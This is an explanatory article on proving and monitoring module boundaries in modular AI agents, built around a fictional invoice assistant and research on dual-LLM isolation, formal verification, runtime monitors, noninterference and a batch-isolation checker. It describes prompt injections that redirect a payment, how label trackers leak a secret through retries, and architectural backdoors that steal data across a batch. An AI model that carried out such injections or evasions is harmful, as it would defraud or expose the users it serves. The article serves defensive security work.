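# Proving or monitoring module boundaries in modular AI systems

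## What a module boundary is and what can cross it

A modular AI system consists of parts, called modules, that each have one job. A module can be a block of weights inside a neural network, a call to a language model, a tool such as a payment interface, or a virtual machine. Each module has a defined interface, which lists its permitted inputs and outputs. Its boundary is the rule for what may pass between it and the rest of the system, and a boundary violation is any influence, data or action that passes in breach of that rule. Safety arguments for modular systems depend heavily on these rules. For example, if the module that reads messages from strangers cannot send anything, the system's builders need not show that it resists every trick a message could contain.

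Suppose a firm hands its invoices to an AI assistant. (The firm, the assistant and all the figures are fictional.) The assistant has three modules. The Reader is a language model that sees the text of incoming invoices, which anybody can write, and returns typed fields: supplier, amount, due date, account number. The Planner is another language model, and it decides the steps, such as looking up the order, paying, and mailing a confirmation. The Payer calls the bank. Together they take 10,000 actions a day. The firm wants two boundaries:

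- Boundary 1: invoice text must not decide which tool the assistant calls.
- Boundary 2: the firm's bank balance must not reach outgoing mail.

### Modules at three levels

At the innermost level, the modules sit inside one network. A block of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, counts as a module if it does one recognisable job, such as handling Spanish. Activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next, cross the boundary between these modules. The firm might care about this level if it wanted a Reader that cannot write code at all. Some researchers train language models so that an operator can remove a capability by removing its block.

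One level up, the modules are the model calls and tools inside an agent, a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools in a loop. The boundary has to run between calls because nothing inside a single prompt can serve as one. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine processes commands differently from data, but a language model only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far, so it has no built-in way to give a developer's sentence more authority than a sentence in an invoice. Text that exploits this is called a prompt injection.

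In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe the dual-LLM pattern, a way to split the calls that they credit to Simon Willison. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. The orchestrator, which is ordinary software, carries results between them. For example, the quarantined model can store an email address under a variable name. The privileged model can then order a message to that variable without seeing the address, which the orchestrator fills in at the time of the call. In the invoice assistant, the Reader is the quarantined model and the Planner is the privileged one. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data across requests, adds the typed fields by having the programming interface force the quarantined model's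 reply into a fixed schema.

The third level is the machinery that keeps programs apart on the ordinary computers where both networks and agents run. An operating system gives each process its own memory, which other processes cannot read. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) contrasts this with the agents it examines, where successive tool calls share a single model context, so one tool's output can influence the next call. Isolation between processes also varies in strength. Containers, the usual packaging for server software, share the host machine's kernel, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that one kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and *SideKernel* (2026) uses this difference to classify sandboxes for coding agents. Engineers have mathematically proved isolation for a few hypervisors, the programs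 that run virtual machines.

The upper levels depend on the lower ones. If an attacker can get from the Reader's process into the Payer's memory, the dual-LLM pattern gives no protection. But a strong lower level does not make up for a weak upper one. For example, a virtual machine keeps memory separate but still passes on whatever the interface permits, including an account number that an attacker chose.

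### Why designers want boundaries, and why training blurs them

The classic reason for a module boundary is least privilege, the principle that each part should get only the permissions its job requires. The Reader needs no bank credentials, so it gets none, and a successful injection into the Reader cannot by itself move money. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners and found that some do not trust the model at all and rely on the surrounding architecture instead. One, who leads a national government's digital platform, described a rule that the language model is never given real personal data. This approach adds considerable overhead because it requires duplicate models, segregated data and more infrastructure.

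Boundaries also let a team test parts separately. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, propose "symbolic seams", checkpoints between modules that accept only data of a declared type and record each decision. If the firm replaced its Reader with a newer model, it would retest the Reader and the adjoining checkpoints but not the Payer. The proposal addresses a familiar problem, which the paper describes with a phrase from earlier work on machine-learning systems, "changing anything changes everything". The design has not been tested in an experiment.

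A boundary also makes a capability easy to switch off. During an audit, the firm can revoke the Payer's bank credential, which stops payments while the Reader continues reading. A trained network usually has no such internal credential to revoke. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce one overall measure of error, which does not ordinarily reward keeping a computation in one place. A network that mixes its jobs may have a lower error.

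Two recent studies measured how much mixing happens and reached different answers. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, searched three language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for neurons dedicated to one domain. For each neuron, they divided its average activity on one domain by the sum of its averages over all four domains, and counted it as selective if the share exceeded 60%. For academic subjects (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, elementary science), none of the 939,008 neurons passed, so the search found no part that could be removed to take out one subject. A simple classifier could still identify the subject from the activations with more than 85% accuracy.

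The result changed for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. Around 1% of neurons passed, and silencing the 2% most selective for a language damaged that language and almost nothing else. The exception was code, where the damage extended to maths, and this matters for safety. When Armstrong and colleagues silenced the code neurons, accuracy on school-level maths problems fell by 16 to 24 percentage points more than when they silenced the same number of neurons at random. In the Llama model, accuracy fell to 5.3%, compared with 29.3% after random silencing, so an operator who switched off coding would also have switched off most of the model's arithmetic.

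Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found more separation in six larger models (24 to 123 billion parameters), using 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer, replaced those neurons' activations with values from a different version of the problem, and measured accuracy on other tasks. Accuracy dropped by 25.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% for tasks in other domains.

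Armstrong and colleagues hold that dedicated neurons form only where the training text falls into separate kinds, such as Chinese and code. This seems to conflict with the Han result, since social and physical reasoning problems can both be written in plain English. The difference may come from model size or from method, as one team selected neurons by how active they are and the other by their estimated effect on the answer. The studies do agree on code and maths, because Han and colleagues place both in the domain of formal reasoning. Partial modules do seem to form in training, but they need not match the modules a designer wants, and an average leak of 2.5% is still far from complete separation.

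### What gets through a boundary that works

Some influence can cross a module boundary even when the software enforces it as designed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must email today's schedule to the user's boss. It fixes its list of tool calls before it opens the calendar, so an injection hidden in the calendar cannot add a call, but the injection can still rewrite the body of the email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models the dual-LLM pattern in the same way, with the injection able only to corrupt an answer. A corrupted answer can still do the firm serious harm. A hostile invoice may induce the Reader to return the attacker's account number, and the Payer then sends the attacker the money using exactly the tool calls the Planner chose, even though Boundary 1 has held.

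The wording of the boundaries also causes problems. Suppose the plan sends amounts above 5,000 euros to a manager and smaller ones straight to the Payer. A number in the invoice now decides which tool runs, which violates Boundary 1 as written, although the firm wants this behaviour. Or suppose the balance is too low and the assistant emails the supplier that payment will be late. The supplier learns something about the balance, even though the email contains no figure. Under a strict standard called noninterference, changing one module's input must change nothing that another module or observer can see. This standard forbids both behaviours, and Dongol considers it too strong for a useful agent. He also distinguishes an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages from one who also sees when each step happens, because timing alone can reveal a secret.

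### Proving in advance, or watching and undoing

One of the two ways to hold a boundary is formal verification, which the builder can do before the system runs. The builder writes the boundary as an invariant, a statement that must be true in every state the system can reach, and constructs a mathematical proof of it that a machine checks. A proof can cover every possible invoice, including those no attacker has written yet, whereas tests cover only some. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes formal verification as valuable for eliminating whole classes of vulnerability, but notes that it cannot eliminate all risk.

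Dongol's main theorem is an example of such a result for an agent that follows a plan fixed before it reads anything untrusted. When the agent first reads untrusted content, a monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. Dongol proved in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking proofs, that an attacker who sees the messages then learns nothing beyond what the same agent would reveal if its model ignored injections. The theorem covers every plan, but it assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, and that a trusted interpreter runs the plan. It does not show that the plan was right. Dongol also points out that a monitor that refuses every call would satisfy the definition, so the firm would have to check separately that its invoices still get paid.

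The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, including whatever the proof assumes. For the invoice assistant, it includes at least the plan's interpreter, the code that checks the Reader's fields, the operating system and the hardware, plus the assumption that the mathematical model matches the software in use. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, note that traditional systems build this base from components that behave predictably, while an agent's base often has a language model at its centre. If an instruction in the Planner's prompt is the only thing that stops a payment, the Planner is part of the trusted computing base, and nobody knows how to prove that it will always follow the instruction.

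Requiring proof also reduces flexibility. An analysis is sound if it never declares a boundary safe when something can cross it, but sound analyses usually reject some harmless systems too. Fixing the plan in advance makes the proof easier, but *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that this works poorly for long tasks such as software engineering, because the agent must keep looking at results and revising its strategy.

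The alternative is to monitor the running system. A monitor can be a gate, which checks an action before it happens and can refuse it, or a detector, which observes behaviour and raises an alarm, often afterwards. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) makes the same distinction between runtime verification, which analyses a record of the execution, and runtime enforcement, which also controls whether an operation goes ahead. A gate in front of the Payer could refuse any account number missing from the supplier register. A good gate also ties its approval to one specific action. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), an approval is valid once, and only for the exact bytes that will run, so nobody can get approval for a payment of 200 euros and use it for one of 20,000.

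A detector for Boundary 2 could search the log of sent mail for the balance. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual loop: observe an event, add it to the record, evaluate every safety property, and on a violation pause the agent, roll it back or call a human. Rollback returns the system to a saved earlier state, called a checkpoint. It works well inside a sandbox with a snapshot of its files, but the bank and the supplier's inbox are outside the snapshot. A wrong payment therefore needs compensation, which is a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund. A supplier who has read the balance can't be made to forget it. Recovery inside the system can also be crude. Bosch and colleagues interviewed an architect in defence surveillance who described an internal test in which a prompt injection got his system to talk about puppies instead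 of ships. The only remedy he could offer was a full reset, which would erase everything the system had learnt.

Monitoring's great advantage over proof is that it can cope with plans nobody foresaw. But the builder has to trust that the monitor sees every relevant action and judges correctly, that an attacker cannot tamper with it, and that the firm can withstand any harm done before the alarm. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. If 100 of the assistant's 10,000 daily actions carried an attack, about one a day would get through, and the attackers could study that one and repeat it.

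Proof and monitoring can be combined, because a gate can itself be the subject of a proof, as in Dongol's theorem. Neither strategy has strong field evidence yet. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents. In one study of agents handling transactions, gates blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Proof can go wrong before any theorem is proved, when plain language is translated into formal language. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. Dantas and colleagues gave most of the field's principal claims the lowest certainty rating, so these percentages may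 well change.

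## Writing the boundary as a property that can be checked

The firm's two boundaries are still too vague to prove or monitor. "The balance must not reach outgoing mail" could forbid only the figure itself, or also anything that hints at it, such as the late-payment notice. To remove the ambiguity, the builder restates the boundary as a condition on runs. A run is the sequence of states the system passes through in one execution, and the builder treats the system as the set of all runs it could produce.

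Most boundaries are statements of one of three kinds:

- Access: a module never performs a certain operation. For example, the Reader never calls the bank.
- Flow: a module's output does not depend on a certain input. For example, outgoing mail does not depend on the bank balance.
- Capability: a skill is available only while a certain module is on. For example, the assistant can move money only while the Payer is on.

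They read alike in English, but some violations show up in a single run and others only when somebody compares several.

### Access statements

If the Reader calls the bank at step 40, the log of those 40 steps is enough to show the violation, and nothing at step 41 can repair it. This makes the rule a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the standard definition. Let S be the set of acceptable runs, and let m ≤ t mean that run t begins with the finite sequence m. Then S is a safety property if, for every run t:

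t ∉ S ⇒ there is a finite m ≤ t such that, for every run t′ with m ≤ t′, t′ ∉ S

Every run that violates the rule has a finite bad prefix that no continuation can make acceptable. To prove that the system obeys the rule, the builder finds an invariant that excludes the bad step and shows that every step of the system preserves it.

"The assistant eventually pays every approved invoice" is not a safety property, because the payment might still come however long the supplier has waited. Adding a 30-day deadline makes it a safety property, because once 30 days pass without payment, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) makes the same point about a maximum waiting time for a shared resource.

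A safety property can also depend on earlier actions. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which he checks with a two-state automaton. The firm could use the same design for "no mail after reading the balance". The automaton starts in the state "balance unread" and moves to "balance read" when the assistant reads the balance. The second state has no transition for sending mail, so an attempt to send is a violation.

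### Flow statements and pairs of runs

To test whether mail depends on the balance, imagine two runs with the same invoices, one with 3,000 euros in the bank and one with 90,000. If the outgoing mail is identical in this pair and in every other such pair, a supplier learns nothing about the balance from the mail. This is noninterference:

for all runs t and t′ of the system: public(t) = public(t′) ⇒ mail(t) = mail(t′)

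Here public(t) is every input except the balance, and mail(t) is the sequence of outgoing messages. Clarkson and Schneider call this form observational determinism, because the system looks deterministic to anyone who cannot see the secret. Boundary 1 also takes this form, since two runs that differ only in the invoice text must make the same tool calls.

A test that judges runs one at a time cannot express this property. Suppose version A of the assistant tells every supplier that payment may be late, whatever the balance, and version B never does. Neither version reveals anything about the balance, so the test has to accept every run of both. Version C sends the notice only when the balance is too low. Each run of C is identical to some run of A or B, so the test accepts C too, even though C's notices reveal that the balance is too low.

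Noninterference is therefore a set of acceptable systems, each of which is a set of runs, rather than a set of acceptable runs. Clarkson and Schneider named such a set of systems a hyperproperty, and every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty and not a property of single runs. Boetius and Leue (2023) explain in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that two runs must also be compared to check that small input changes never alter a neural network's answer anywhere in its input space.

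A builder can still use one-run methods to prove a two-run statement. Clarkson and Schneider show that if a violation never involves more than k runs, it is enough to prove an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side, a method called self-composition. For Boundary 2, the builder pairs two copies that have the same invoices but different balances, and proves that their mail always matches. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) applies self-composition to neural networks.

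Observational determinism is too strict for a system whose behaviour varies for reasons unrelated to the secret, such as the order in which it schedules its work. Generalised noninterference tolerates this variation. For any two runs, it requires a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other, so whatever the supplier sees is possible with any balance. It can also take more memory to check. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, reports that, on a finite model, the memory needed to check observational determinism grows with the logarithm of the model's size. Generalised noninterference can need memory polynomial in that size, because the checker must also find the third run.

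Under the looser definition, upgrading a module can introduce a leak even when the new version passes a test against the specification. Suppose the specification lets the Planner mail suppliers in any order, and a new version first mails the suppliers whose invoices the balance can cover. The specification permits every order this version produces, but the order now reveals something about the balance. Clarkson and Schneider show that removing permitted runs can break a hyperproperty in this way, though it can never break a property of single runs. Observational determinism avoids the problem because removing runs cannot create a mismatched pair.

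### Capability statements

"The assistant can move money only while the Payer is on" combines two claims. The first is that no run moves money while the Payer is off. This is a safety property, and its bad prefix ends with a payment. The second is that at least one run moves money while the Payer is on. A system that never pays anybody violates the second claim, although none of its runs is wrong by itself.

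Boundaries around skills inside a network are harder to state. "With the code block off, the Reader cannot write code" usually means that its accuracy on a set of programming tasks falls below a chosen threshold. Accuracy is an average over many runs, so no single run can show whether the statement holds. Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example from service contracts: a system can have a few very slow runs and still keep its mean response time under one second. The statement also has to name the tasks, which are only a sample of what the skill covers.

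The firm would presumably also want the Reader to keep its other skills, and checking this requires comparing the network with and without the block. When Armstrong and colleagues switched off a model's code neurons, they also removed much of its ability to do arithmetic. Checking a statement about code alone would not have revealed that loss.

### What a monitor can enforce from one run

Schneider asked what a monitor can enforce if it watches the steps of one run and stops it when the next step would violate the policy. Firewalls work this way, and so does a gate in front of the Payer. The monitor has no access to the program's text, so it cannot determine what the program would have done with other inputs.

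Schneider derives three conditions that a policy must meet for a monitor to enforce it, which together describe a safety property. First, the monitor has only the current run to judge, so the policy must be a test that each run passes or fails by itself. Second, once a prefix fails, every continuation must fail too. The monitor can't foresee the rest of the run, so it can't let a failing prefix through on the chance that later steps will correct it, as the run might end right there. Third, every bad run must have a prefix that already fails, because the monitor can only reject a run after finitely many steps.

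So no monitor of this kind can enforce noninterference exactly. Such monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties, because a gate can block some events, such as a payment, but not others, such as the arrival of day 30.

A gate can still protect a flow boundary by enforcing a stricter safety property that implies it. Schneider notes that monitors marketed as preventing information flow do this. For example, a gate could forbid the assistant from sending mail after it reads the balance. If the decision to look up the balance does not itself depend on the balance, this rule keeps mail from revealing it, because any mail is sent before the lookup. However, the rule also prevents the assistant from checking that the money is there and then mailing a confirmation.

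A detector could instead store old runs and compare each new one with them. A naive version slows down as the store grows, so *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, by Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, develops an efficient method. Even an efficient detector needs the right pair of runs, and the firm's log may never contain two days with the same invoices but different balances.

### Monitors that hold actions back

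A monitor can enforce more properties if it can do more than stop the run. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), model such monitors as edit automata, which can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one on its behalf. Suppose every payment must have a matching entry in the ledger. A run that has paid but not yet made the entry is invalid, but making the entry would make it valid, so the requirement is not a safety property. A monitor that can only stop runs would have to stop them before the payment, even those that would have gone on to make the entry.

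An edit automaton holds back the payment and lets the Planner continue as if it had gone through. When the Planner makes the ledger entry, the automaton releases both actions together. If the Planner never makes the entry, the payment never reaches the bank.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method enforces every "renewal property" that allows a program to do nothing and for which a computer can decide whether a finite run is valid. In a renewal property, an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid. Renewal properties include every safety property and any rule that a run must consist of complete transactions. A rule that the program must eventually close every file it opens is not a renewal property if several files can be open at once. A program could close each file eventually but always have another one open, so its endless run would be valid but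 have only finitely many valid prefixes.

Edit automata still check one run at a time, so they cannot enforce noninterference. The method also fails when the program cannot continue until an action has happened outside the monitor's control. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email, where a monitor cannot simulate sending a message and then supply the recipient's real reply. The invoice assistant would have the same problem if the ledger entry had to include the bank's confirmation number, because the monitor could not hold the payment back until the entry was ready.

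### A secret that leaks through the branch not taken

Builders who want to monitor flow anyway usually attach a label to each value. A dynamic label tracker marks the balance as secret, along with anything the program computes from it and any variable the program assigns inside a branch that depends on a secret. A gate then refuses to send mail if the content, or the decision to send it, carries a secret label. This program gets past such a tracker:

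```
1  low = true
2  covered = true
3  if balance > 5000:  low = false
4  if low:  covered = false
5  if covered:  send mail "You will be paid on time"
```

| Line | Balance 9,000 | Balance 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | `low` becomes false, marked secret | skipped; `low` stays true, public |
| 4 | skipped; `covered` stays true, public | `covered` becomes false, public |
| 5 | mail goes out | no mail |

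The mail goes out exactly when the balance is above 5,000 euros, yet `covered` has a public label in both runs. When the balance is 9,000, the program skips line 4 because of a secret, but the tracker only marks assignments that the program carries out. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) trace the example to Fenton and the version in ordinary code to Denning. They found the same leak in CaMeL, a label-tracking defence for agents.

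One repair is static analysis, which examines the program before it runs. It checks both sides of every branch that depends on a secret and marks as secret each variable that either side could assign. It marks `low` at line 3 and `covered` at line 4 whatever the balance is, and rejects the mail at line 5. It also rejects some safe programs. If both sides of a branch on the balance set the greeting to "Dear supplier", the greeting reveals nothing about the balance, but the analysis still marks it as secret. Static analysis also needs the code in advance, which is a problem for agents that write code as they go.

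The other repair keeps the dynamic tracker but stops the run when the program tries to assign to a public variable inside a secret branch. Garby and colleagues credit this rule, called no-high-upgrade, to Austin and Flanagan. With a balance of 9,000 the run now stops at line 3, and with 2,000 it finishes without sending anything, so the supplier gets no mail either way. The rule also stops some safe programs, such as one that sets a public variable in the branch and never uses it again. Garby and colleagues also apply the rule to a language model's conversation history, so a program that has branched on a secret may not add a message to a conversation labeled public.

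### Runs that stop and models that vary

Stopping the run leaves a small leak, because anyone who notices the stop learns that the balance is above 5,000 euros. Termination-insensitive noninterference allows this leak because it compares only pairs of runs that both finish. The termination-sensitive version also rules out pairs in which one run finishes and the other never does. Clarkson and Schneider show that finite observations cannot always reveal a violation of this version, since a run that has not finished yet may still finish with the right output.

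A leak of one bit per run matters little unless an attacker can repeat the run. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's tracker sits inside an ordinary, untracked retry loop. An attacker who controls the retries can ask a new yes-or-no question each time and watch whether the run stops. If the balance is a whole number of euros below 1,048,576, 20 questions that each halve the range can find it exactly.

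A language model normally samples its reply at random, so two runs with the same invoices and the same balance can produce different mail. Observational determinism would therefore reject nearly every assistant that lets a model write its mail. Generalised noninterference is too weak, because it restricts which outputs are possible but not how likely they are. Suppose the model opens its mail with either "Dear" or "Hello", and uses "Dear" 99% of the time when the balance is low and 1% of the time when it is high. Both greetings are possible in both cases, so generalised noninterference holds. But a supplier who thought the two cases equally likely would be 99% sure of a low balance after reading "Dear".

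Probabilistic noninterference closes this gap by requiring every output to be equally likely whatever the secret is. For any mail x, public input p and balances b and b′:

Pr(mail = x | p, b) = Pr(mail = x | p, b′)

Garby and colleagues needed a version that also allows stopped runs. Their definition requires a single distribution, with total probability at most 1, that gives every output at least as much probability as it has under either balance. Suppose the model picks "Dear" or "Hello" with equal probability, and a gate stops the run if the balance is low and the model picked "Dear". With a high balance, the supplier sees each greeting half the time. With a low balance, he sees "Hello" half the time and nothing otherwise. The program satisfies the definition because the high-balance distribution gives each greeting at least as much probability as the low-balance one does.

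Garby and colleagues also bound the leak. The statistical distance between the two cases (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outputs) is at most the average of their probabilities of not finishing. In the greeting example, the distance and the average are both 0.25, so the bound is exact. The protection is therefore good only if runs rarely fail to finish. They proved in Lean, a proof checker like Isabelle/HOL, that the property holds for every program in their agent language, including programs that a model writes during the run.

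### Declassification

Even with these adjustments, noninterference forbids behaviour that the firm wants, such as the late-payment notice. Declassification is a deliberate, recorded exception that lets labelled data cross a boundary. In the formula, it narrows the pairs of runs that count:

for all runs t and t′: public(t) = public(t′) and released(t) = released(t′) ⇒ mail(t) = mail(t′)

If released(t) is the list of answers to "does the balance cover this invoice?", the assistant may send late notices but reveal nothing else. A supplier who sends many invoices of different sizes could still narrow down the balance, much like the attacker with the retry loop, so the firm might also limit how many notices each supplier can receive.

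Boundary 1 restricts the influence of untrusted text, so it needs an exception in the other direction, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. In their example, a program forces a model's reply into a fixed set of n tags before trusting it, which limits an attacker's influence to log₂ n bits. The firm's rule that amounts above 5,000 euros go to a manager has two outcomes, so each invoice can influence the choice of tool by one bit. If the gate in front of the Payer accepts only the 200 accounts in the supplier register, a malicious invoice controls fewer than 8 bits of the account number and can at worst send the money to the wrong supplier.

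Garby and colleagues argue for writing each exception as an explicit command in the program. If exceptions are built into the tracker, as in the agent defence FIDES, someone reviewing a run cannot tell an intended release from a leak. They also proved that, in their language, endorsing untrusted data does not weaken the guarantee for secrets.

### The specification gap

A proof establishes the property somebody wrote down, which may not be the one the firm wanted. In the case of the redirected payment, a proof of Boundary 1 would not reveal that the firm also needs an access rule that the Payer pays only accounts in the register.

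A written property can be true without ruling anything out. Garby and colleagues' theorem on endorsement lets the builder choose how to divide labels into a trust part and a secrecy part. If the builder puts everything into the trust part, endorsement can remove any label, and the theorem is trivially true.

Tests of their agent also show that a proven guarantee does not rule out every successful attack. On a set of banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs even though label tracking was always on. This need not contradict the proof, because the agent's plan may endorse untrusted data, and after that the guarantee covers only secrets.

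The firm can narrow the gap by testing each written statement against cases it has already judged. The late notice should pass, and a mail that quotes the balance should fail. Testing Boundary 1 against the redirected payment would expose the missing register rule before anyone began a proof.

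## Proving that one part of a network cannot influence another

Once the boundary is a precise condition, the builder can try to prove that it holds. A neural network runs as a computational graph, a list of operations such as additions and matrix products, each of which takes its inputs from earlier ones. If no chain of operations leads from one part of the graph to another, the first part cannot influence the second, whatever the weights are. This proof takes little computation because it depends only on the graph's connections. If a chain exists, the builder has to use the weights to prove a limit on how much the first part can influence the second, which takes far more computation.

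### Several customers in one batch

Suppose a hosting company runs the invoice assistant's Reader for many firms. To keep its processors busy, the server combines several requests into a batch, runs the model once on the batch, and sends each firm its own row of the output. Each row is a module, and the boundary between rows requires noninterference, meaning that changing one firm's invoice must leave every other firm's extracted fields exactly as they were.

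*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can break the boundary between rows in a batch. Someone who can edit a model's graph before deployment can make it give one customer's output to another, or let one customer control what another receives. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the edit because it stays inactive until a secret trigger appears. The edit adds only about 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte model. Because firms often download models that strangers have converted or fine-tuned, Küchler and colleagues wrote the Batch Isolation Checker, a program that tries to prove before deployment that a graph keeps the rows separate.

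### Following labels through the graph

For each tensor (an array of numbers) in the model, the checker creates a second array of the same shape, called a shadow tensor. The shadow tensor records whose input may have affected each number. The analysis has three stages:

1. The checker gives every number in customer 1's input the label 1, every number in customer 2's input the label 2, and so on. Weights get a neutral label. It also notes which label it expects in each row of the output.
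2. It goes through the graph and computes the labels of each operation's output from the labels of its inputs.
3. It compares the labels that arrive at the output with the expected ones. If customer 1's row contains any label other than 1, the checker flags the model as potentially unsafe for batching.

The rules for the second stage are mostly simpler than the operations themselves:

| Operation | What happens to the labels |
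|---|---|
| Function of one number, such as a sine | The result keeps the label |
| Function of two numbers, such as addition | The result combines both labels |
| Matrix product, convolution, maximum | The result combines the labels of all the numbers that enter it |
| Reshaping a tensor | The labels move with their numbers |
| Copying numbers by index | Each such operation has its own rule |

A full list of customers for every number would take a lot of memory, since a batch can be large and a tensor can hold millions of numbers. But the verdict depends only on whether a number has one customer behind it or several. The checker therefore stores just the lowest and the highest label. Customer 1's data starts as (1, 1), customer 2's as (2, 2), and a weight as (+∞, −∞). To combine two labels, the checker takes the smaller of the lows and the larger of the highs:

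(1, 1) ⋆ (+∞, −∞) = (1, 1)

(1, 1) ⋆ (2, 2) = (1, 2)

If the low and high entries are equal, the data comes from one customer; otherwise it is a mixture. Later operations can only lower the low entry or raise the high one, so they cannot turn a mixture back into one customer's data. A separate flag marks random values. The checker can read a fixed index directly from the graph, but when a random number decides which row to copy, it must allow for every row.

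The noninterference claim follows from these rules. If a number does not have customer 2's label, neither does any number used to compute it, back to the inputs, so changing customer 2's input cannot change it. If every number in customer 1's output row has only the label 1, that row depends on no other customer. The checker thus proves a statement about pairs of runs without comparing two runs. A model's graph has very little branching, which makes this easier than for ordinary software, where complicated branching usually limits such an analysis to finding possible leaks.

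Like other sound analyses, the checker rejects some harmless graphs. Suppose a graph adds customer 2's number to customer 1's and then subtracts it again. The result is customer 1's original number, but its label is still (1, 2).

### A batch of two

For example, a batch might contain row A from the firm and row B from another customer. The model first multiplies the batch by a weight matrix that turns each row (p, q) into (p + q, q). Each number in the product depends on only one row and the weights, so no number carries both rows' labels.

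The model then quantises the result, which means that it rounds each number to one of 256 levels to save memory and time. In dynamic quantisation, the model chooses the size of the rounding step while it runs, from the range of the numbers it finds. If all the numbers are positive, the step is the largest number divided by 255. Here the model takes the largest number in the whole tensor:

| | Label | Row B is (2, 3.1) | Row B is (20, 31) |
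|---|---|---|---|
| Row A, (0.5, 0.62), after the product | A | (1.12, 0.62) | (1.12, 0.62) |
| Row B after the product | B | (5.1, 3.1) | (51, 31) |
| Largest number in the tensor | A and B | 5.1 | 51 |
| Rounding step | A and B | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Row A after rounding | A and B | (1.12, 0.62) | (1.2, 0.6) |

The firm sent the same data both times, but its result changed because the other customer sent larger numbers. The change is only a rounding error, but it still violates noninterference. Using a separate maximum for each row would avoid the problem by keeping the labels separate.

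### Leaks in published models

This leak is common. Küchler and colleagues applied the checker to 1,680 model files, about a terabyte in total, from 519 repositories on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The files were in ONNX, a standard format for computational graphs. The checker proved that 361 files kept their rows apart and found leaks in 269. The leaks came from the DynamicQuantizeLinear operation, which computes its range over the entire tensor, including other customers' rows. The leaks appear to be unintended, and Küchler and colleagues think they may be difficult to exploit.

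The other 1,050 files got neither verdict. To reach the label analysis, a file had to pass a format check, have tensor sizes that could be fixed in advance, use batching, and contain only operations for which the checker has a rule. Of the 630 files with a verdict, 43% leaked. But the scan deliberately included 8-bit versions of the models, so this share is weak evidence about models that run at higher precision. Each proof also covers only one set of input dimensions. An attacker could hide an edit that takes effect only at another size, so an operator has to check every variant it serves. This is practical because even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes on a server with 32 virtual processors and no graphics processor.

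Rows can also mix in mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, that each process only some of the tokens. Under expert-choice routing, each expert ranks all the tokens in the batch and takes a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. Suppose an expert takes two tokens, and the firm's tokens score 0.7 and 0.6. The expert processes both if the other customer's best token scores 0.5, but a token scoring 0.9 would displace the firm's second token, which can change the firm's output. Küchler and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Hayes and colleagues and by Yona and colleagues, which found that such routing can leak user data between requests, though inefficiently.

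### What the graph proof assumes

The checker examines only the graph, so its guarantee depends on several assumptions about everything else:

- The server assembles the batch correctly and returns each row to the right customer.
- The compiler translates the graph faithfully. A compiler that added numbers in a different order for larger batches would make the last decimal places of the firm's output depend on how busy the server was.
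- A customer's position in the batch reveals nothing about anyone's data.
- The software that stores intermediate results between steps, outside the graph, keeps customers apart.
- The shapes of the tensors contain no secrets. If the length of an invoice is sensitive, the operator can pad all the requests to the same length.

Küchler and colleagues also exclude timing. If a long request in row B delays the whole batch, the firm might infer something about that request from the wait. The rules for the operations are also part of the trusted computing base, since one wrong rule could lead the checker to approve a graph that leaks.

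### When a path exists

Label analysis works between rows because models normally process rows separately. Within a row, a language model uses attention to relate tokens to each other, so each token can draw on all the earlier ones. If the bank balance and an invoice are in the same prompt, nearly every later number gets both labels, and the analysis can show only that a path exists. Blocks of weights are similarly hard to separate, because each layer in a typical language model reads from a running sum and adds its result to it. An early block can therefore affect every later one unless something such as a mask of zeros cuts it off.

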